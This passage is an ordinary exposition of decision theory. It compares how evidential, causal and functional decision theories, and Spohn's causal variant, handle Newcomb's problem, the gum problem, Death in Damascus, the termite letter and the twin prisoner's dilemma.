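You can have a principled reason to take one box without accepting a theory of this kind. The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT, in which a good forecast is reason enough. One objection is that EDT tells people to avoid gum that would help them. Schwarz, who doesn't follow EDT himself, thinks that Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases in which EDT goes wrong would have to be highly unusual. In realistic cases, the tickle defence lets you chew the gum. You still have reason to take one box if the forecast is good enough, because it can match your choice more closely than anything you know about yourself before you choose. An evidential theorist can therefore take one box and cooperate with a twin, and can also chew the gum except in the unusual cases where the tickle defence fails.

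Ahmed has also argued against CDT. His *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a variation on an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death already had an appointment with him. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case, in which Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to you, and fleeing costs $1,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Letting it decide where you go would give you a 50% chance of survival.

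Followers of EDT and FDT buy the coin. A follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she assigns probability q to Death being in Damascus, she puts her chance of survival at q in Aleppo and 1 − q in Damascus. One of these is at least 50%, so the coin seems to offer her no advantage, and she keeps her dollar and dies. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong. Still, the case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because nobody arranged the rewards in advance and she could have bought the coin.

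EDT also goes wrong in some problems with predictors, and the tickle defence doesn't help. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, you have heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and you won't. Once the letter arrives, paying implies that the house is sound and refusing implies that it has termites, so under EDT you pay, however well you know yourself. But paying doesn't protect the house. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they lose an extra $1,000 whenever their house is sound. Under both CDT and FDT, you refuse.

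In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He adds your decision situation, meaning the beliefs, wants and intentions from which you act, to the usual causal diagram as a cause of your act. In Newcomb's problem, it can also cause the prediction, since the Predictor studies it. You then consider the effects of being in a situation that leads to one-boxing, which include a full box. This is close to TDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn among the people who had similar ideas, but he relies on ordinary causes instead of the result of an abstract computation.

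The gene in the gum problem comes before your decision situation and isn't an effect of it, so on Spohn's approach you chew. The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder because your state of mind doesn't cause your copy's. Both come from whatever made you alike, so the argument for taking one box doesn't carry over by itself. Spohn had defended cooperation separately, in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), by proposing a kind of equilibrium in which players may treat their choices as depending on each other. TDT and FDT use a single rule for Newcomb's problem, the gum problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, but to apply it you need to know which computations are the same.
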